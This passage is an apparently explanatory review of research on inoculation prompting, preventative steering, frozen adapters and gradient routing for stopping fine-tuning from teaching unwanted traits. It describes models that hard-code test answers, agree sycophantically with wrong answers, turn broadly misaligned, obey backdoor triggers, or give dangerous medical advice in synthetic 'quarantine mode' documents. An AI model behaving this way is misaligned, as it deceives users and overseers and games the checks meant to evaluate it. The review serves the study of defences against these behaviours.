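The supplied cue was a sentence in the training prompt, such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." Models trained with it did much better on the reversed data than both the original model and models fine-tuned without it. The best of six such instructions recovered most of the accuracy lost to the planted correlation. Even the worst did much better than PTST, which made little difference here. Instructions that named the wrong topic, such as food or shoe size, worked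 much less well, so changing the prompt between training and test does not fully explain the benefit.

No training example contradicted the shortcut, which makes the result more surprising. In the experiment by He and colleagues with a prefix that was always correct, a product of experts left the main model with nothing to learn from. The ambiance tag is less informative than that prefix because it only narrows the score to two or three values, and the model still has to read the review to choose among them. If the scores are equally common, this leaves one bit to learn from each review that mentions ambiance and about 1.6 bits from each of the others. Learning about tone to make these finer distinctions probably helps the model on the reversed data too.

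Llama could also rate reviews to some extent before fine-tuning, so part of the benefit may come from preserving that skill. It can't all come from that, since the instructed models beat the original one.

The researchers repeated the experiment with food as the planted topic and no tags, which made the shortcut harder to see. The method again beat every baseline. When they put the ambiance instruction back at test time, accuracy on the reversed data fell, so the model could still use the shortcut when instructed to.

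### Hacked tests, flattery and insults

Wichers and colleagues' other three settings involve habits closer to those that worry AI developers. In the first, the training answers cheat on programming problems. Each prompt describes a function and gives one test it must pass, and the answer is a function that always returns the value the test expects. For example, if the function should find the smallest prime divisor of a number and the test uses 10, the answer always returns 2. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2 7B, a base model without instruction training, and counted a solution as correct only if it also passed two hidden tests.

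Every instruction that asked for such cheating led to more correct solutions at test time than PTST. Two of the four produced a model that solved more problems than the original model, although every training answer was a hack. The researchers think this is probably because the hacks still teach the model to write correct syntax and follow instructions. The wanted trait here was therefore fairly modest, and the data contained no examples of real problem-solving. Replacing the instruction with an example of a hack worked about as well as the best instructions.

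In the second setting, a user proposes an answer to a problem about greatest common divisors, and the reply praises the user, confirms the answer and works through the solution. The user is always right in training, so Gemma 2B Instruct learned to agree with wrong answers too. Most instructions telling the model to treat the user's answer as correct reduced this agreement, though accuracy usually fell slightly. Instructions to praise the user reduced the praise but not the agreement with wrong answers, and some increased that agreement.

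For the last setting, the researchers collected 24,000 replies from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's views, and selected those that were both persuasive and toxic. Four of the five instructions to be unpleasant lowered the harassment score of Qwen 2 7B further than PTST did. Another language model also rated the replies slightly more persuasive, but it may rate polite replies higher, so the arguments may not have improved.

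### Broad misalignment from narrow data

Tan and colleagues used a single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant.", to counter emergent misalignment from three datasets. Two came from earlier work, one of insecure code and one of answers that exploit a flawed grading method. The researchers wrote the third, which consists of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. GPT-4.1 became misaligned after training on it even though none of the answers is harmful.

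Tan and colleagues asked each model eight open questions 100 times each and counted the answers that a judge model scored below 50 out of 100 for alignment, leaving out incoherent ones. The instruction greatly reduced misalignment for all three datasets, and also worked on GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-32B. They suggest that training on odd tastes shifts the model towards a malign character, and that the instruction accounts for that shift in advance. If so, the instruction should make answers expressing odd tastes more likely even before fine-tuning, although malice has no obvious connection with those tastes.

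The models kept their narrow habits when the instruction was removed, and they scored about the same on two tests of general knowledge as models trained without it. But as Riché and colleagues point out, anything that hampers generalisation would suppress a broad trait and spare a narrow one. In one result that fits this objection, models trained on the grading exploits still exploited similar tasks but were much less likely to hard-code answers to unfamiliar programming problems.

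*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested the method on models pretrained on data chosen to encourage aligned behaviour. Such models might be less likely to follow an instruction to be evil, which would weaken the cue. The paper compared two of them with a model pretrained on unfiltered data, all with 6.9 billion parameters. After fine-tuning without the instruction, 6.6 to 7.3 per cent of answers were misaligned across the three models, so the special pretraining offered little protection by itself. A strong inoculation prompt cut this to between 0.2 and 0.3 per cent in all three.

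For weaker prompts, the evidence that pretraining makes no difference is less precise. The statistical test treats effects within three percentage points of each other as equivalent, a wide margin when the whole problem is about seven points. The paper's other findings are more useful for understanding the mechanism. Prompts that elicited the trait protected better than placebo prompts, and some protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present at test time. If training had only tied the misalignment to the prompt, restoring the prompt should have brought all of it back.

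### A trigger in half the data

In another experiment, Tan and colleagues defended GPT-4.1 against a backdoor. They mixed 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a rare trigger string in the user's message, with 6,000 examples of secure code without it. A model fine-tuned on this mixture gave misaligned answers whenever the trigger appeared. To prevent this, they added the same instruction to all 12,000 examples: the assistant is malicious, but only if the user's message contains an unusual token. This made the trigger largely ineffective, even though the instruction didn't specify the trigger or which examples were poisoned. An instruction simply to be malicious and evil, which doesn't fit the secure half of the data, was much less effective.

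In the online discussion of the two papers, a member of Tan's group took this to mean that an instruction has to be consistent with all the examples it accompanies. Wichers replied with a conflicting result from his own group, which had added a request for hacks to a dataset of half hacks and half correct solutions. Every such instruction they tried on Qwen 2 worked well.

The data may explain the difference. The backdoor examples contain a token that separates the bad answers from the good ones, so the model can learn a simple rule for when to misbehave, and the test includes that token. In the mixed programming data, nothing in the prompt shows which answers are hacks. Neither group has tested this explanation.

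### Which instructions work

Small changes in an instruction's wording can greatly affect how well it works. The table pairs instructions that worked with similar ones that worked less well or not at all.

| Unwanted trait | Worked better | Worked less well |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment from insecure code | "You are malicious." | "You are evil." |
| Agreeing with wrong answers | "Behave as if the above solution is correct." | "Respond as if the above solution is correct." |
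| Rating reviews by their tags | "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." | "Give reviews with the ambiance category a higher sentiment than other reviews." |
| Toxic replies | "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" | A request for a reply that would set off an automatic moderation filter |

Wichers and colleagues propose trying each instruction on the model before fine-tuning and picking the one that produces the most unwanted behaviour. The correlation between how strongly an instruction elicited the behaviour beforehand and how well it worked in training was 0.57 for test hacking with Mixtral (0.60 in an appendix), 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.69 for toxicity and 0.90 for the restaurant reviews.

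These figures probably overstate how well the method works. They cover neutral and irrelevant instructions as well as real candidates, so they partly reflect the obvious difference between asking for the trait and not asking for it. Choosing among several sensible requests is harder. Even if it isn't inflated, a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation between instructions, and in the sycophancy setting some instructions with similar elicitation strength performed very differently.

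Qwen 2 is a more serious exception. None of the instructions made the model hack tests before fine-tuning, yet several worked well. Wichers and colleagues attribute the lack of hacks to the base model being poor at following instructions. Perhaps the model learned to connect the request with the hacks early in training, before it had learned much hacking by default. If so, an instruction's success depends on how quickly the model can learn to use it as a cue, and elicitation strength is only a rough guide to that speed.

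Tan and colleagues varied how strongly a prompt elicits a behavior without changing the prompt's wording. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to speak German when the system prompt was "You are Alice." and Spanish when it was "You are Bob." Then they fine-tuned it on German answers under the Alice prompt. The model still spoke Spanish under the Bob prompt. When the second round used "You are a helpful assistant." instead of the Alice prompt, the model spoke German even under the Bob prompt. The Alice prompt gave no protection when the researchers skipped the first round.

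So a prompt can become an effective cue once the model has learned what it stands for. The last comparison isn't perfect, because the first round also taught the model to choose its language based on the name in the prompt. In another version, where Alice stood for capitals and Bob for Spanish, the Bob prompt worked about as well as directly asking for Spanish, but the Alice prompt was clearly weaker than directly asking for capitals.

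Sometimes the meaning of an instruction seems to matter less than a single word in it. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection to that trait. Tan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that it loved owls and had it write about 30,000 lists of numbers. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those lists, named the owl as its favourite animal 25 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent before. Adding "You really love owls." to the training prompts prevented the increase, and so did an instruction to hate owls, but an instruction to love birds did not. The researchers suspect that the numbers mainly make the word "owl" more prominent in the model, in which case any sentence containing the word could prevent the increase. They describe these results as preliminary.

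### Predicting the side effects

An instruction can also produce some of the wanted trait, and then training teaches less of that too. Wichers and colleagues derive this from a simple model. Suppose a judge scores answers for some trait from 0 to 100. Let T₀ be the original model's score under the ordinary prompt, Tₛ its score with the instruction, and T* the score of the training answers. If training fits the data completely, the model's score with the instruction present changes by T* − Tₛ. Under the ordinary prompt, the score changes by some fraction α of that amount, so the final score there is

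T = T₀ + α(T* − Tₛ)

If α is 1, training has the same effect with and without the instruction. If α is smaller, the change partly depends on the instruction, which is called conditionalization.

Suppose a trainer has a dataset of playful and empathetic answers but wants the model to learn only the empathy. In this example, α is 1 and the scores are invented. Playfulness starts at 20 and is 80 in the data. If an instruction already raises it to 80, there is nothing left to learn, so playfulness without the instruction stays at 20. Empathy starts at 40 and is 70 in the data. If playful answers also tend to be warm, the same instruction might raise empathy to 65. That would leave only 5 points to learn, and the model would finish at 45 instead of the 70 it would reach with ordinary fine-tuning.

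Something like this happened when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on playful, empathetic answers. Asking for playfulness during training kept the model from becoming playful, but also kept it from learning empathy. The method worked well on playful, brief answers, where brevity was the unwanted trait. The model learned almost as much playfulness as in ordinary training and hardly any brevity, presumably because asking for brevity doesn't make answers more playful.

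To check the formula, they measured eight traits, including optimism and scepticism, under two instructions for each of the two datasets. In these 32 comparisons, α was usually close to 1, and somewhat lower for large changes. A trainer should therefore measure the wanted trait as well as the unwanted one when testing instructions. The correlations in the previous section cover only the unwanted trait.

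The formula doesn't easily explain why the line about Spanish weakened the capitals in GPT-4.1. A request for Spanish should hardly make capitals more likely, so Tₛ for capitals would be near zero. The weakening would then have to come from a lower α, meaning the capitals had come to depend partly on the line.

If the instruction produces more hacking than the data contain, T* − Tₛ is negative and training pushes hacking down, which might explain why asking for hacks can help when only half the data are hacks. One of Wichers's collaborators gives much the same explanation in the online discussion. This explanation could apply to Mixtral, where one instruction also worked on half-clean data, but not to Qwen 2, which didn't hack tests when asked.

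### Where the protection weakens

Longer training can undo the benefit. In the programming and Reddit settings, Wichers and colleagues found that with more training on bad data, the model's rate of bad behaviour approached that of a model trained without the instruction. They suspect that training gradually overrides the model's original understanding of the instruction, and suggest mixing in data that teaches it to follow instructions in general. Their evidence comes from preliminary experiments.

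Adding the instruction to clean data can also train the model to disregard what the prompt asks for. When the researchers did this, the model became worse at following instructions in the Reddit setting but not in the programming one.

A system prompt may also still bring out the unwanted trait. Tan and colleagues gave their inoculated insecure-code models various system prompts at test time. The models very rarely gave misaligned answers with no system prompt, or with one asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The prompt "You are evil." easily brought misaligned answers back. More surprisingly, "You write insecure code." and "You write secure code." both did so to some degree. The title of the first version of their paper describes the method as able to "suppress" traits, whereas the version published in 2026 uses the more cautious "reduce trait expression".

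Tan and colleagues found something similar in models from an earlier experiment by Betley and colleagues. In that experiment, users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, and the models did not become broadly misaligned. Tan and colleagues argue that the teaching context acted as an inoculation prompt. The models still wrote insecure code, and they gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time when the system prompt was "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity". The original model gave none under the same prompt.

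Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of the six models they tested more likely to misbehave when asked. One of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, hacked tests on request more often than the same model trained without the instruction, and complied more with harmful requests unrelated to programming. In the Reddit setting, by contrast, the inoculated model was less abusive even when the prompt asked for a mean reply.

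The trainer must also know which behaviour to ask for. In the discussion of the two papers, Wichers reports that specific requests work better than a general instruction to obtain reward by any means, which would not require this knowledge. His explanation is that current models can't work out from a vague request which behaviour the training data will reward. They don't show that behaviour at the start, so training still has to teach it, and they then also show it under ordinary prompts.

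## Giving the cue as a token, a vector or an adapter

An instruction works as a cue only if the model understands and follows it. Because it uses ordinary words, later prompts may also resemble it by accident. Researchers have therefore tried cues less like ordinary language: a new token whose meaning the trainer teaches, a vector added to the model's activations, and a frozen set of extra weights. Users are less likely to reproduce these cues, but the trainer has to build them first.

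### A token with a taught meaning

A new token has no meaning to the model, so it can't account for anything in the data until earlier training gives it one. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) do this during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They add a "quarantine" token to the vocabulary of Nemotron 3 Super, a base model with 120 billion parameters. Then they train all its weights on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents about quarantine mode, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. In these documents, AI systems misbehave in quarantine mode and behave normally outside it. In one document, a user has jaw pain and a heavy left arm, and the assistant advises them to take ibuprofen and wait. A researcher explains in a note that the assistant would have recommended emergency care outside the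 mode.

Next, the researchers train the model to hold conversations, using data that doesn't mention the token. Finally, they fine-tune it on risky financial, medical and sports advice, with the token in the system prompt. The method needs no frozen part, and afterward the trainer removes only the token from the prompt.

Midtraining reduced misaligned answers from 49 to 21 per cent on new questions of the trained kind, and from 41 to 17 per cent on other tests, compared with a model that had the same system prompts but no midtraining. The researchers also wrote versions of the advice in German, capitals, Shakespearean English and verse, to see whether a harmless trait would survive. German and Shakespearean English carried over about as often as with an ordinary inoculation prompt, but capitals and verse did so less often. The ordinary prompt, which needs no midtraining, reduced misaligned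 answers more on questions of the trained kind and about equally on the other tests.

It is also unclear how much the token's meaning contributes. In control experiments, the documents linked the token to baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or said that the mode changes nothing. These documents reduced misalignment on the other tests by an average of 13 points, compared with 20 for the documents about unsafe behaviour. So perhaps two thirds of the broad effect does not depend on linking the token to unsafe behaviour, and conditionalization is an obvious possible explanation. The documents' subject mattered more on questions like those in training, where the control documents reduced misalignment by 9 points and the documents about unsafe behaviour reduced it by 32.

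The method is also hard to tune. Of the amounts tested, 300 million tokens of documents worked best, and misalignment rates rose again at 1.8 billion. The recipe did not work reliably on a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family.

Using a new token did not prevent accidental triggering, as it was meant to. Prompting the fine-tuned model with "You are an AI assistant in quarantine mode.", which uses the ordinary word instead of the token, raised misalignment on questions of the trained kind from 21 to 51 per cent, about as high as without the midtraining. "Simulation" gave 43 per cent and "sandbox" 38. None of these prompts had such an effect before the fine-tuning on risky advice. This is probably because the trainer has to explain the token in ordinary words, which then become associated with it. But the test prompts also copy the phrasing of the training prompts, so the experiment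 can't show whether their meaning or their phrasing triggered the misalignment. After a version of the experiment with reinforcement learning, negating the training prompt or replacing the token with a synonym also often brought the misbehaviour back, though results varied widely between runs.

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, use a token for a different purpose. They want a model to keep its knowledge of dangerous biology but refuse to share it, while still answering harmless questions in neighbouring fields. They first continue pretraining on biology documents, putting the token in front of the roughly 40 per cent of sentences that an automatic score rates as hazardous. Then they fine-tune on 2,000 hazardous multiple-choice questions with the token just before the answer, and on 500 of the same questions with no token and a refusal as the answer. They leave the token out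 of the loss so the model never learns to write it, and the provider omits it when serving the model.

The refusals are in effect clean examples, so the method doesn't depend on absorption. It deliberately teaches the conditionalization that trainers usually want to avoid. With Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 79.2 to 17.9 per cent, while average accuracy on biology, virology and non-scientific subjects fell only from 79.7 to 74.2. Training on the refusals without the hazardous answers reduced the two figures to 1.9 and 47.9, because the model also began refusing harmless questions. When the sentences weren't marked beforehand, accuracy on hazardous questions fell only to 36.9 per cent.

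The model still has all the hazardous knowledge. When the provider puts the token at the start of the model's answer, accuracy on the hazardous questions returns to 80.4 per cent. A user can't recover the knowledge by typing the token into the question, because the model has learned to respond to it only at the start of an answer. But anyone with the weights could put it there, and Lee and colleagues claim protection only for models served by a provider that controls the token. For a trainer who wants to absorb an unwanted trait, it would be a failure if the trait were easy to recover.

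### A vector added to the activations

Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses no prompt during fine-tuning. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, follow their recipe for computing the vector. They prompt a model to answer a set of questions with the unwanted trait, then with its opposite, and a judge model discards answers that don't fit. They run the model on both sets and average its activations at one layer over all the answer tokens. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

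v = h̄(trait) − h̄(opposite)

During fine-tuning, they add it to that layer's output h at every token:

h̃ = h + εv

The number ε sets the strength of the added vector. The vector and the original weights stay fixed while a low-rank adapter learns from the data. After training, the trainer stops adding the vector and keeps the adapter.

Grant and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers to everyday questions. A judge model scored the fine-tuned model's malice from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 with no defence, 33.3 with steering, and 31.6 with inoculation prompts drawn at random from a set of three. Steering with a random vector of the same length or a vector for sycophancy gave almost no protection, so the vector's direction matters.

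To make the comparison fair, the researchers had chosen strengths at which steering and prompts reduced the wanted trait, writing in capitals, by about the same amount. They tested this by rewriting the malicious answers in capitals and measuring the share of the fine-tuned model's writing that was in capitals. It was 99.4 per cent with no defence, 50.8 with steering and 54.8 with prompts. Stronger settings prevented nearly all the malice but also blocked the capitals.

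The two methods differed more on a model that was already malicious. After further training on malicious answers, the model's score was 61.0 points lower with steering than with no defence, while the three prompts changed it by only 0.7 points. A single fixed prompt did somewhat better than three. On a mildly malicious model, it lowered the score by 4.8 points, compared with 28.2 for steering.

A cue that only absorbs unwanted learning should not change a trait the model already has, because it only removes the reason to learn more of it. But a vector can overshoot and, like an overconfident bias-only model, push the weights in the opposite direction. The researchers' gradient measurements are consistent with this. Steering reversed the training pressure along the vector, while prompts only brought it close to zero.

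Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserves general knowledge. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) checked what else it changes in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on sycophantic or hallucinated answers raised the relevant trait to between 89 and 100 per cent. With the strongest steering they tried, between 28 and 95 per cent remained, depending on the model and trait. General knowledge and the coherence of the answers hardly changed.

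But the hallucination vector affected refusals far more than hallucination. In the largest model, it cut the success rate of harmful requests on a standard test set from 91.2 to 6.3 per cent, while hallucination fell only to 70.0 per cent. Most of the change in refusals came at low steering strengths, where hallucination was still above 96 per cent in every model. Fine-tuning on hallucinated answers seems to weaken refusals by itself, and Tang and colleagues suggest that steering mostly counteracts this side effect.

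The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, which varied between safety tests. In one model, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training run, so a change of that size could be noise, but the drop from 91.2 to 6.3 per cent is too large to dismiss as noise. A trainer who uses a vector should also measure behaviour other than the trait the vector is named after.

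Preventative steering also shares a limitation of prompting, because the standard recipe computes the vector from a prompted model's answers. When Riché and colleagues tried preventative steering on traits that prompts barely elicit, the usual filter discarded every pair of answers. They had to keep the pairs that differed most, even if neither answer showed the trait strongly.

### A frozen adapter

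An adapter avoids this limitation because the trainer can teach it the unwanted trait from examples. Zhou, Lu and colleagues had the idea in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models* (2023), two years before inoculation prompting. They trained a low-rank adapter, which they call a security vector, on 100 harmful answers while keeping Llama-2-7B-Chat frozen. During the later fine-tuning, they froze the adapter and trained the model's own weights, then switched the adapter off.

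They took one refinement from Huang and colleagues' work on unlearnable photographs. While preparing the adapter, they also occasionally updated the model's weights to fit the harmful data, and retrained the adapter after each update. This was meant to keep the adapter effective as the weights changed during fine-tuning.

After ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples, 55 per cent of the model's answers to harmful requests received the worst possible harmfulness score. With the adapter attached during training, none did. When the data also included facts about 100 invented people, the model learned all of them, and still none of its answers received the worst score.

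This is a fairly easy test of selectivity, because the facts and the harmful answers were in separate records. Ten examples that train the model to call itself AOA, an "absolutely obedient agent", come closer to the harder problem. After fine-tuning with the adapter, the model called itself AOA when asked how to shoplift but still refused to help.

The protection weakened when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned at five times the learning rate they had used to train the adapter. Training the adapter at the higher rate restored the protection. A frozen cue can evidently become less effective if fine-tuning changes the rest of the model too much.

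Riché and colleagues put the wanted and unwanted traits in the same answers. They kept the original model frozen and trained two adapters on separate collections of conversations, first the inoculation adapter and then the task adapter. In one experiment, they had a language model rewrite 5,000 ordinary chat answers to be severely misaligned and trained the inoculation adapter on the rewritten answers. They then froze that adapter and trained the task adapter on reckless sports advice translated into French. They repeated the procedure with eight other combinations of model and traits.

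| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stating how confident it is | Poetic style |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Citing academic sources | Misalignment from medical advice |
| OLMo 2 32B | Technical terms | Misalignment from financial advice |
| Qwen2.5 7B | French | Capitals |
| Qwen2.5 7B | French | Misalignment from sports advice |
| Qwen3 32B | Advertising products | Misalignment from sports advice |
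| Llama 3.1 70B | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Capitals | Hate speech |
| Gemma 2 27B (base model) | Capitals | Sycophancy |

The inoculation adapter seemed to work as well when it was trained on different conversations from the task adapter. In six of the set-ups, the researchers also trained an inoculation adapter on the same questions as the task adapter, and it suppressed the unwanted trait no better, within the margin of error. A trainer could therefore build one adapter for a trait and reuse it.

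On average, the plain inoculation adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly, but the model kept less of the wanted traits than with prompting or preventative steering. To improve this, the researchers added a gate that adjusts the frozen adapter's strength for each token. If A and B are the frozen adapter's two matrices and x is the input, the adapter contributes

B(g(x) ⊙ Ax), with g(x) = σ(Wx + b)

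Here σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Only W and b are trainable in the gate. It starts half open and learns 30 times as fast as the task adapter, so that it can adjust before the task adapter has learned much. A second version also turns the task adapter down wherever the frozen one is turned up:

B₁(g(x) ⊙ A₁x) + B₂((1 − g(x)) ⊙ A₂x)

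The subscript 1 marks the frozen adapter and 2 the task adapter. The trainer discards the gates together with the frozen adapter.

With the first kind of gate, models kept about as much of the wanted trait as with preventative steering and showed less of the unwanted trait. With the second kind, they kept about as much of the wanted trait as with ordinary fine-tuning, but suppressed the unwanted trait only about as well as with steering. The gates resemble the learned weight in Clark and colleagues' Learned-Mixin and may have the same weakness, because training can close the gate and let the task adapter learn the unwanted trait. A gate that starts half open also weakens the cue at the start of training, which could explain part of the difference.

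These rankings are tentative. They average nine set-ups with very different results, and the confidence intervals are so wide that the researchers draw no firm conclusions beyond those set-ups. The intervals for individual misalignment tests are probably too narrow, because the researchers treated 480 answers to 48 questions as independent. The comparison also somewhat favours the older methods, because in the four misalignment set-ups the researchers reported the best of three prompts and the best of three steering vectors but trained only one inoculation adapter.

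### Traits that no prompt could bring out

The last three rows of the table give the clearest evidence for adapters. In the cipher, the first letter of each word moves seven places along the alphabet, the second eight places, and so on. Llama 3.1 70B couldn't write this way even when the prompt spelled out the rule. The researchers fine-tuned it on 50,000 enciphered French answers. Ordinary fine-tuning began to teach it the cipher, and an inoculation prompt didn't prevent this. With any of the three kinds of inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, although it never saw a plain French word during fine-tuning.

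In the hate-speech set-up, the model refused the inoculation prompt, and the prompt then failed to suppress the trait, but the adapters suppressed it. The base model in the last row follows instructions poorly, so an adapter trained directly on sycophantic conversations would have learned to follow instructions as well as to flatter. To avoid this, the researchers first trained a temporary adapter to follow instructions and kept it attached while the inoculation adapter learned sycophancy. These inoculation adapters reduced sycophancy only partly, but no other method reduced it at all. Preventative steering did well in the other two set-ups, despite the difficulty of computing a vector.

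Riché and colleagues replaced the adapter with random weights of the same overall size to check that its content matters. The results were about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait reduced the unwanted trait somewhat, but it also reduced the wanted one. The researchers suspect that the model learned to condition both traits on the adapter's presence. This could also explain some of a relevant adapter's effect, although a relevant adapter suppressed the unwanted trait significantly more than the unrelated one did.

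Adapters also leaked less than prompts. The researchers tested three of the set-ups with system prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure, shared a keyword with it or mentioned the subject of the training data. Models trained with inoculation prompts often showed the unwanted trait under these system prompts. Any increase in the trait in models trained with the plain adapter also appeared in the original model. Adding the first kind of gate brought back a little leakage, and adding the second kind brought back clearly more, though still much less than prompting caused.

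An automated auditor also searched for user messages that would trigger misbehaviour. For the plain adapter and the first gated version, it found none that raised misalignment significantly above the original model's rate. Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence, since the search could have missed some. But there is good reason to expect less leakage, because no prompt can resemble a set of weights in the way that "quarantine mode" resembles the quarantine token. Direct requests for the unwanted trait still worked, though they also worked, less strongly, on models fine-tuned on clean data.

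### The adapter as a bias-only model

An inoculation adapter plays nearly the same part as the frozen bias-only model in a product of experts, and under an approximation the mathematics is the same too. Let W be the original weights, Δ₁ the change made by the frozen adapter, Δ₂ the change made by the task adapter, and z the model's scores for the possible next tokens. If both changes are small,

z(W + Δ₁ + Δ₂) ≈ z(W) + JΔ₁ + JΔ₂

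where J measures how the scores respond to a small change in the weights. The softmax turns sums of scores into products of probabilities, so

p ∝ p₀ · exp(JΔ₁) · exp(JΔ₂)

This is a product of the original model's probabilities p₀, a factor for the unwanted trait and a factor for whatever the task adapter learns. Discarding the frozen adapter removes the factor for the unwanted trait.

The approximation leaves out terms that contain both Δ₁ and Δ₂. These terms exist because the frozen adapter adds weights inside the network, which changes the activations that the task adapter receives at later layers. The task adapter can therefore learn something that works only while the frozen one is attached. In a product of experts, the two models are combined only at the output, so the main model computes the same thing with or without the other model.

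Riché and colleagues suggest that any part of the unwanted trait the task adapter still learns builds on the frozen adapter and stops working without it. The same could happen to the wanted trait, which might be why models trained with the plain adapter keep less of the wanted trait.

The bias-only model is also easier to check than an adapter. It outputs probabilities, which a trainer can compare directly with how often the shortcut is right. A trainer can judge an adapter's strength only from the whole model's behaviour, and that strength can change as the task adapter learns.

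### Choosing which weights learn

Another approach controls which weights can learn from which examples, instead of supplying a ready-made cue. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) set aside a region of the network for unwanted material. On examples labelled as unwanted, they block or weaken updates to the other weights in the region's layers, so that most of the learning happens in the region. The whole network still makes the predictions during training. Afterwards they delete the region, then briefly train the remaining network to repair the damage.

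They use "absorption" for an effect they noticed when they labelled only some of the unwanted data. The labelled examples create features in the region that also help predict the unlabelled examples. This reduces the error on the unlabelled examples, so the rest of the network learns less from them. Gradient starvation works by the same shared-error mechanism, except that here the region learns the unwanted material during the same training run.

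Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to write about forests. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, gradient routing removed more of this ability than filtering out the labelled stories did, but it made the model worse at other stories. They also trained a 700-million-parameter model and routed just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to one region. Deleting that region at first harmed ordinary text more than text on virology. After the repair and a little retraining on virology, the loss on virology texts was 0.18 higher than before the deletion, and the loss on ordinary texts was 0.03 higher. The increase on virology texts was almost the same when the 20 tokens were left out of the calculation, so the region had learned more than the words routed to it.

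*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, a 2026 paper, applies a similar idea to models made of many "expert" modules, where a router sends each token to a few experts. Tokens related to hazardous knowledge go to designated experts, which learn most of what the model learns from those tokens. The developer removes these experts from the public version and can keep the full model for authorised users.

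Cloud and colleagues found no absorption with an older modular method that gives unwanted data its own module but uses only one module per layer for each example. The module for forest stories wasn't used to predict the unlabelled forest stories, so it couldn't reduce the error on them, and the rest of the network learned about forests anyway. A supplied cue fails for the same reason on examples that lack it.

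## Does shortcut learning explain the results?

So far, the main reason to link supplied cues to shortcut learning is that the two look similar. Two papers from 2026 allow a closer check. One derives a formula for what a model still has to learn when a cue is present, and the other measures how cues affect the loss and the gradient.

### A formula for explaining away

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from training with a reward, which is a score for each answer. The training raises the average reward but penalises the model for moving far from where it started. The ideal result has a known form:

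π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, π₀ the model before training, π* the ideal trained model, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt.

A reward usually mixes several qualities. Bhalla and colleagues write it as a product of concept scores, where cᵢ(x, y) measures how clearly the answer shows concept i:

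π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · ∏ᵢ cᵢ(x, y)^(1/β)

Let u be the unwanted concept and P a prompt that asks for it. The prompt accounts for u if

log π₀(y | x, P) − log π₀(y | x) ≈ λ log c_u(x, y)

The left side is the boost that the prompt gives to answer y before any training. The condition requires this boost to depend only on how clearly the answer shows u, and λ sets its size. Fine-tuning with P in place starts from the prompted model, so training has less to add. The exponent on c_u falls from 1/β to 1/β − λ, while the exponents on the other concepts stay the same. If λ equals 1/β, the model has nothing left to learn about the unwanted concept. If λ is larger, the exponent is negative and training pushes against that concept.

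The same reasoning applies to ordinary fine-tuning, which has no explicit reward. Bhalla and colleagues treat the example answers as the output of an ideal model and work backwards to the reward that would have produced it. In the earlier calculation for the Spanish records, the added line raises the log-odds of a Spanish answer from −4.6 to 2.9, and matching the data requires 4.6. The line supplies about four fifths of the required change.

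This closely resembles a product of experts, with the prompt supplying the factor that the bias-only model supplied there. The match is exact in a version that Bhalla and colleagues write for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(βΔ + λA)

where σ turns a score into a probability. Δ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and A is how much the prompt alone does so in the untrained model. Adding a frozen score to a trained one before σ is a product of experts with two labels. Bhalla and colleagues don't draw this comparison, so it is an inference from the formulas. Both methods also need an independence assumption, which for Bhalla and colleagues is that the concepts are independent of one another.

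The derivation describes training with the prompt present and assumes that whatever the model learned carries over once the prompt is removed. It therefore doesn't rule out conditionalization, in which the model shows what it learned only when the prompt is present. In the four main experiments of Wichers and colleagues, though, models largely kept the wanted abilities without the prompt.

### Goblins in the training data

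Bhalla and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B, using Dolci, a large public collection of post-training data. They rewrote about 5 per cent of the answers to show one of five traits: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, refusal to take sides, or a habit of mentioning goblins. This came to 87,000 answers for supervised fine-tuning and 13,680 pairs for DPO. The model poisoned with the goblin habit mentioned goblins in half of its answers on a set of reasoning tasks.

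They then tried four remedies in the DPO stage. One was an inoculation prompt, which they attached only to the preferred answers. For the goblin trait, this prompt was an instruction to use the word "goblin" three to six times per answer as a metaphor for problems. The others were a steering vector, a penalty subtracted from the reward, and a filter that removed individual tokens. All four substantially reduced the traits, though the filter was less reliable for diffuse traits such as formality.

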